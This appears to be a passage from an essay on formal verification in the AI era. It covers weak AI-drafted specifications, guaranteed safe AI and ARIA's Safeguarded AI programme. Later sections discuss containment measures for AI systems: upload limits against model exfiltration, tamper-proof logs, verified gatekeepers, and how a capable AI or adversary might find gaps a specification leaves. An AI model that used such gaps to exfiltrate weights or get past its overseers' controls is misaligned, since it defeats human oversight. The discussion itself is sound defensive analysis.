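| Accepted programs tied to the specification file | 1.9% | 2.7% | 2.3% |

The bottom row needs two caveats, both of which Vempaty and colleagues give. The earlier team's prompt contained an example without a postcondition, and the model copied that pattern. A postcondition can also be meaningful without mentioning the specification file. For a function that should double a number x, "the result equals 2x" is a good postcondition, but it would fail this check. The programs were not mostly wrong either, since 92.6% of those for HumanEval passed its basic tests. But the table does show that "99.1% verified" was almost worthless as a measure of proven correctness, because about 95% of the accepted programs had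 no statement of what they should return.

The second experiment is more troubling for anyone who hopes to automate specification. Vempaty and colleagues used their own system, in which one agent writes a specification and the system rejects any program whose postconditions don't refer to it. The system can still accept a bad specification. They give the example of a function that should return the largest number in a list, but whose specification requires only that the result be at least zero. A program that returns 0 for the list [5,3,7] meets this specification.

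On one set of exercises, 124 of 1,080 fully verified programs (11.5%) failed hidden tests, and on another, 229 of 1,545 (14.8%) did. Weak specifications are one possible cause, but errors in the tests or in translating the programs from Dafny to Rust could also contribute. The data do not separate these causes.

A further check tested the specifications more directly by turning each postcondition into a small program and seeing whether it accepted right answers and rejected wrong ones. Of the 1,316 programs in the second set that had passed the hidden tests, only 535 (41%) passed this check and three related ones. Since the programs had already been verified and tested, most of the failures presumably lie in the specifications. The exercises were short and had clear instructions, and nobody disagreed about what the programs should do.

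### Three views of what verification should promise

Kleppmann, Keles and Wayne each discuss how valuable a proof is once proofs are easy to produce. None of them was replying to Dodds.

In December 2025, Kleppmann predicted that AI would make verification mainstream. He would rather have an AI system prove its code correct than have people review the code. He agrees with Dodds that the hard part will become the specification, but he thinks writing one is far easier than writing a proof by hand, and that AI can help. This is reasonable for a sorting function, but a team spent years on the specification for PDF, and the proofs did not cause the delay.

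Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, thinks the first part of that prediction has come true, and it makes him uneasy. People used to assume that a "formally verified" compiler had a meaningful theorem behind it, because the proof had taken years and other researchers had reviewed it. He guesses that AI has multiplied the amount of "formally verified" software perhaps a thousandfold, far more than reviewers can examine. So he wants people to stop calling software verified and instead list the properties they proved and everything the proof assumes. Bhargavan (2026), in *The strengths and limits of formal verification*, had begun revising his company's documentation along these lines in February. The AWS caveats show that such a list can be written but is hard for a buyer to read.

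Keles also argues that correctness gets harder to define as software gets closer to its users. He compares a database to a car's engine and a user interface to its seat. One can state some properties of a good seat, but no formula fully defines one. This is more an analogy than an argument, but it allows for systems like browsers, which have both kinds of parts.

Hillel Wayne, who writes the newsletter *Computer Things*, considers a specification sufficient if the client would accept any program that meets it. A client who doesn't care about the order of ties can therefore specify sorting with just conditions (1) and (2), without settling what sorting "really" means. This somewhat weakens the claim in Dodds's title, since clients need only a specification that is good enough for their purpose.

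The test is stricter than it looks, though, because conditions (1) and (2) also allow a program that takes a year to sort ten numbers, which no client would accept. A client can leave such requirements unstated when hiring a human programmer, but may have to write them down when using an automated search for any program that meets the conditions.

### Who checks a specification that AI drafts?

Galois has no single account of what makes verification difficult. *You Can't Patch Your Way Out of This*, from Galois, describes proof as the most difficult and time-consuming part and presents AI as the way to automate it. Dodds, who also works there, expects specification to hold people back. His experiment suggests that AI can draft definitions but that checking them requires an expert.

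Other tests had similar results. *A benchmark for vericoding* (2025) reports a manual check of a small sample of successful AI-written proofs, in which roughly 9% of the specifications were too weak and another 15% were poor translations. In *The proof is in the spec*, Tolmach and Klaus (2026) collect further cases, including a study in which an agent's Lean statements compiled 89.5% of the time but matched the original meaning only 60.5% of the time. Tolmach and Klaus work for a company that sells verification, so they have an interest in showing that customers still need experts, but the figures they cite come from other researchers.

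One of their examples shows how the choice of a variable's type can make a false claim provable. Someone asked an AI system to formalize the deliberately false claim "if 3ˣ = 5, then 3ˣ⁺² = 51". The right answer is 45, since 3ˣ⁺² = 9 × 3ˣ = 9 × 5. The system wrote the claim in Lean but declared x to be a natural number. No natural number satisfies 3ˣ = 5, because 3¹ = 3 and 3² = 9. A statement of the form "if A, then B" is true whenever A is impossible, so the formal version was a theorem and Lean correctly accepted it.

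Drafts can also describe the wrong system. Researchers asked Claude for a TLA+ model of the code that keeps copies of the database etcd consistent. Claude wrote what was essentially the textbook model of the underlying algorithm, which passed every check but had little to do with etcd. A person can guard against this with a second proof, that the code matches the model. category.xyz's *finding bugs that frontier models miss* first proved a property of a model of its blockchain's balance rules, and later proved that the actual C++ function was equivalent to the model. The work began before anyone wrote the code, and just stating the rules precisely enough to prove something exposed a bug in the design.

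Having a second AI system review the draft helps only partly. In another study that Tolmach and Klaus cite, AI judges missed a quarter of the faulty specifications. *claimcheck* (2026) tries to make the judge's task easier. One model translates the formal specification into plain English without seeing the original request, so it can't fill gaps with what the customer probably meant. The translation is then compared with the request. If someone asked for a sorted list and the translation requires only that the output be in order, the missing requirement to keep all the items should stand out. Dafny's verifier had accepted every defective specification in the Dafny part of the test.

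*libshrincs* (2026) implements part of a signature scheme proposed for Bitcoin. Language models wrote most of its proofs, but the project leaves the review of the definitions, the assumptions and the final theorem to people. Its developer wrote a tutorial that teaches readers with no knowledge of Rocq how to review them.

A plain-English version can also help when the request is incomplete. If a customer asks for a staff list sorted by age, a specification that allows ties in any order does not contradict the request, so comparing the two will not reveal the omission. But a customer who reads "people of the same age may appear in any order" may realize that the order matters to them.

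## Specifying the behaviour of AI systems

In his essay on Galois's blog, Dodds treats AI as a source of cheap proofs and does not discuss verifying AI models. He had taken up that question in his talk of December 2024, *Proofs in the Wild*. There Dodds ranked seven kinds of system, from the easiest to specify to the hardest:

1. Cryptographic algorithm
2. Operating system
3. Document format
4. Cyber-physical system (software that controls physical equipment), such as a nuclear reactor
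5. Web browser
6. AI-driven chemical synthesis tool
7. Generic conversational AI

Further down the list, systems become more complex, more ambiguous and harder to reason about, and their users disagree more about what they should do. They also become more "open world", meaning nobody can list in advance everything they will have to deal with. Dodds thought industry only really had examples of the first two levels.

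The ranking is a practitioner's judgement, and it omits compilers, hardware and cloud services, which Dodds lists among the successes. In the same talk he described HACMS, a DARPA project that produced verified drone controllers and flew an unmanned helicopter that withstood attacks by a team of testers. A drone is a cyber-physical system, so people had evidently proved something useful at level four. But those proofs covered software components such as the microkernel seL4, and a correct microkernel can still run a program that crashes the helicopter. The ranking works better for specifications of whole systems than of their parts.

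Even systems that are easier to specify take work. Dodds's example is Cerberus, a highly accurate model of the C programming language, which took several person-years of building, testing and discussion. He thought there were almost no tools for systems that are hard to specify.

### From an operating system to a chemistry tool

Dodds compared two specifications that look equally simple. The one for an operating system is "Data should not flow from high to low security domains". To prove that a system meets it, engineers tag all data with a security level, describe each of the system's operations in logic, and show that no operation breaks the rule.

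Suppose a very small system has two levels, high and low, and three operations. A program can create an empty file, delete a file, or copy a file's contents into another file of the same or a higher level. A state is safe if no low file contains high data. Creating an empty file or deleting a file keeps a safe state safe. Copying does too, because high data can only go into high files. A system that starts in a safe state therefore stays safe through any sequence of operations. This is the same kind of argument as the one for insertion sort.

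If the designers add a "publish" operation that moves an approved document from high to low, the proof fails at that operation, and they have to decide whether publishing is a permitted exception. Dodds also asked what users of such systems might do and whether the behaviour of hardware and physics is in scope. A user could read a secret on the screen and retype it in a low file. A high program could also send a signal by keeping the processor busy while a low program measures the delay. Engineers can exclude both cases by stating an assumption, as AWS did with its caveats, but attackers can violate it.

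The specification for the chemistry tool is "Do not generate chemicals that harm humans". Here the plan would be to describe the harmful chemicals and prove that a guard program rejects them all. Write H for the set of harmful chemicals and G for the guard. The theorem would be:

G rejects c, for every c in H.

A guard that rejects everything satisfies this condition, just as the program that returned an empty list satisfied the requirement that its output be sorted. The specification therefore also needs a condition on what G must let through, which makes the exact boundary of H important.

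Dodds saw three difficulties in defining H. The first is scientific. Whether a substance causes harm depends on the amount and the person, so defining H would require a detailed probabilistic model of chemistry and human biology. Someone would then have to choose the probability of harm above which a chemical belongs in H.

That choice leads to the second difficulty, which is that "harm" is partly a social and legal term. Doctors and patients accept side effects from a cancer drug that they would not accept from a headache pill. A perfect model of biology would not contain that distinction, so the specification would have to take it from law and custom.

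The third difficulty is combinations. In the operating system, a sequence of safe steps is always safe, but two chemicals, such as medicines, can each be safe alone and dangerous together. With only 30 approved substances, there are more than a billion ways to combine two or more. Nobody could check them one by one, so the specification would need a general theory of how substances interact and how people might use them together. It would also have to cover substances a customer could buy elsewhere.

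A narrower specification would avoid most of this. The tool's makers could prove that it never produces anything on a regulator's list, which would mean comparing each output with the list. Such a proof might be worth having, but the specification replaces "harm humans" with "appear on the list", so the proof would give no protection against a substance that the regulator hadn't considered.

### Guaranteed safe AI

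Dodds had in mind a research programme that its supporters call guaranteed safe AI. Dalrymple and colleagues set it out in a May 2024 paper, *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*. In their proposal, a world model describes how the AI system's actions affect its surroundings, a safety specification defines which outcomes are acceptable, and a verifier checks a proof that, if the world model is right, the system meets the specification.

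A boiler shows how this could work. Suppose an AI system controls the heater and the water must stay below 100°C. The world model is that the water warms by at most 5 degrees in a minute when the heater is on, and never warms when it is off. At the start of each minute a small gatekeeper program reads the temperature T. If T is 90 or more, it switches the heater off for that minute, and otherwise it lets the AI decide. There are two cases:

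- If T < 90, the water is still below 95 a minute later, whatever the AI does.
- If 90 ≤ T < 95, the heater is off and the water does not get any warmer.

So water that starts below 95 stays below 95. The proof holds for any AI system, however large or badly trained, because it doesn't depend on the AI's internals. It does depend on the world model, so a switch that sticks in the "on" position would make the theorem irrelevant.

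*Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, a critical post on the Alignment Forum, compares guaranteed safe AI with the way structural engineers model forces in a bridge, but adds that it aims for much more, because its supporters hope to get strong proofs by adding a formal safety specification. The boiler needs one number for its specification and two sentences for its world model, while a chemistry tool would need the set H.

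Dodds was sceptical but did not dismiss the idea entirely. He saw a big divide between plausible cases and "science fiction", called for experiments, and found it unclear whether anyone was making progress on specifications. He thought AI might help scientists build accurate models of the world. He also saw probabilistic programming, in which programs represent uncertain quantities, as a possibility, but was unsure whether anyone can reason about probabilities at scale, how to keep checking a model against a changing world, and whether probabilities mean much when an adversary chooses the inputs.

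The British research agency ARIA funds the largest programme described here, Safeguarded AI, which began in 2024. ARIA first aimed to show that AI could do valuable work in safety-critical fields under mathematical guarantees, and to build a consensus that people should deploy powerful AI only behind verifiable gatekeepers. In the revised plan of May 2026, the programme's director, Ammann (2026), gives up the second aim for now, explaining that AI progressed faster than expected and that timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely. ARIA moved £18 million from training AI models to building tools for formal modelling and proof, and chose cybersecurity as the first field of application.

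This puts the programme's early work near the top of Dodds's ranking, although Ammann does not give the difficulty of specification as a reason. The longer-term aims, which cover energy grids, medical devices, clinical trials and scientific models, fall lower in the ranking.

Ammann largely agrees with Dodds about specifications. She expects trust to depend more on the specifications and their assumptions as AI produces more of the proofs. The programme therefore funds tools that help people state their goals, including goals that several parties hold only in part or have never put into words. Other tools are meant to search draft specifications for edge cases and hidden assumptions. A separate strand of the programme uses ideas from economics and voting theory to study how groups with different attitudes to risk could agree on a specification.

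The thesis also proposes a form that safety specifications might take. One example is an upper limit on the probability of a harmful outcome, compared with what would have happened if the system had done nothing. For the chemistry tool, this could be:

P(harm | the tool is used) − P(harm | the tool is not used) ≤ ε.

That is an improvement on "do not harm humans", because it accounts for the risk that exists anyway. But people still have to decide what counts as harm and how large ε may be, and they need a world model good enough to estimate both probabilities. Ammann treats those decisions as a problem for social science as well as mathematics, which seems right. ARIA's plan is a serious response to Dodds's doubt, but it describes work to be done by the end of 2027 and does not yet include an agreed specification for a system at level six or seven.

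### Proofs about the model itself

Zac Hatfield-Dodds, a different person from Mike Dodds, gives three reasons for thinking people expect too much of verification in AI safety. He maintains Hypothesis, a testing library that he estimates a million developers use. In his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, he says he likes formal verification and wants it in a portfolio of methods, but objects to papers that overclaim.

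His first reason concerns weights, the numbers a model learns in training and uses to compute its answers. Even a small model has a few billion of them, far more than verification tools can usefully handle. Researchers can simplify the problem by treating the weights as exact real numbers, but computers round their results. In double-precision arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. A proof about exact numbers is therefore about a slightly different system from the one people run, and he considers such proofs irrelevant.

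This objection is about how much work proof takes, and it may weaken as that work decreases. Even so, a trained model is hard to prove theorems about. A proof about insertion sort can use the purpose of each step, but a language model is a very long calculation in which no step serves to keep the answer honest or harmless.

Hatfield-Dodds's second reason is closer to Dodds's argument. He thinks a world model and a safety specification only move the problem, since someone then has to show that the model matches the world. He would rather people spent the time asking directly what could go wrong and why. His example is a proposal by Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro to require proof that the output of DNA synthesis machines is safe for humans. He reckons this would take a thousand years of progress in microbiology.

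The boiler example suggests that moving the problem from checking an AI system's decisions to checking a world model can sometimes be worthwhile. Testing whether a heater warms water by more than 5 degrees a minute is much easier than testing every decision an AI system might make. For human biology, the move does not look worthwhile, because the world model is harder to check than almost anything else in the project.

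His third reason concerns plans to have AI write verified software. He broadly favours this, but not as a replacement for generally capable AI. Explicit software won't match machine learning at the tasks machine learning does best, so people will keep using learned models for those. He also expects someone to turn any AI tool into an agent by asking it repeatedly for the best next action and carrying out the answers.

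Omohundro replied that formal methods are underrated, and that any approach that works against powerful AI has to use them. He expects AI that is very good at mathematics to make verified software and hardware common. In a comment on *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, he adds that engineers should design systems whose safety they can verify. This answers the first objection well, since nobody has to verify an arbitrary model if they can build a more suitable system. It answers the second less well, because a chemistry tool designed for verification still needs a definition of harm.

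The keynote *Formal Methods for Frontier AI Systems*, given at the programming languages conference PLDI in June 2026, offered a more optimistic view of present-day models. According to its abstract, new methods can certify safety properties of chatbots and agents, including secure code generation and the risk of catastrophic conversations. The speaker promises guarantees that generalize better than those from benchmarks or red teaming, in which testers try to provoke bad behaviour.

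Researchers can get a statistical guarantee about a chatbot without analysing its weights. If they draw 300 conversations at random from a defined population and find no dangerous answer, they can say with 95% confidence that the true rate of dangerous answers is below 1%. This is because, if the rate were 1% or more, the chance of finding none would be at most 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. The specification consists of a population of conversations and a test for "dangerous", and people can write down both. But the guarantee covers only that population, and someone who wants a dangerous answer will look for unusual conversations. Dodds's doubt about probabilities and adversaries concerns this case.

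### Proofs about the software around the model

AI models run on conventional software, such as operating systems, network controls and programs that allocate processors. Engineers wrote this code and can reason about it, and some of these systems belong near the top of Dodds's ranking. A proof about this software can establish limits on what a model can do, but not what it will try to do.

*AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, suggests several such proofs. One would guarantee that an AI agent cannot upload more than a set amount of data to outside networks. With a limit of one gigabyte a day, copying out a stolen one-terabyte model over the network would take 1,000 days. The specification is a single inequality, which can be written without defining harm. The guarantee is very partial, because an agent could still leak a password, which takes up only a few bytes. The agenda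 also suggests complete, tamper-proof activity logs and strict boundaries between agents that share infrastructure. The boundaries would require verified compilers or runtime systems.

Keystone, a project involving Imperial College London and EPFL, is already working on software of this kind with money from ARIA. *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (2026) explains that the team wants machine-checked proofs for the programs that pass users' queries to language models and return the answers. Many customers' queries may share one processor, so a fault could leak one customer's data to another or let an attacker shut down the service.

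The natural specification is that what one customer sends must not affect what another receives, which resembles the specification for the operating system. Taken literally, this is too strict, because a busy customer slows everyone else down. The designers have to decide how much delay to allow and whether an attacker could learn anything from the delay. These are specification questions, but a team that controls the service can answer them, much as the makers of the banking app could define "confirmed".

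In its call for these projects, ARIA says that "speed from AI does not require trust in AI". That is true of the proofs but less true of any specifications AI drafts.

RAND, an American research institute, recommends a similar approach for whole data centres. Its *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) proposes protecting models from hostile states with strict partitions, one-way data links, and formal methods. RAND believes these centres could be built today with proven technology.

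Some supporters of this work accept that a specification will never fully match the world. A proof can ensure that the code matches the specification, so attackers have to look for something the specification left out, such as the processor delays described above. These supporters see verification as one layer of defence among several, useful even if a sufficiently capable AI could get past it. Omohundro would rather try to close the gap between the specification and the world as well.

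*Subversion Resistance for Free from Formal Verification* gives the main reason to use proof against a very capable AI, which is that a proof rules out every attack that would violate the specification, including ones no human would have devised. According to the post, this protection depends on people managing to write the specification.

Dodds's argument is therefore strongest for the behaviour of general-purpose models. "Be helpful and do no harm" has none of the five traits he looks for, and its users disagree about it more than PDF vendors disagree about inline images. The argument gives much less reason to doubt proofs that customers' data is isolated or that uploads stay within a limit, because the boundary is clear and someone has the authority to settle doubtful cases.

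One proposal involves both kinds of proof. It would let an AI act on the world only by submitting code together with a proof that the code meets a specification written by the AI's overseers. This could work now for a function that sorts a list, but for a hospital's booking system the overseers would first need to write the specification, and they might have only two slides describing the system.
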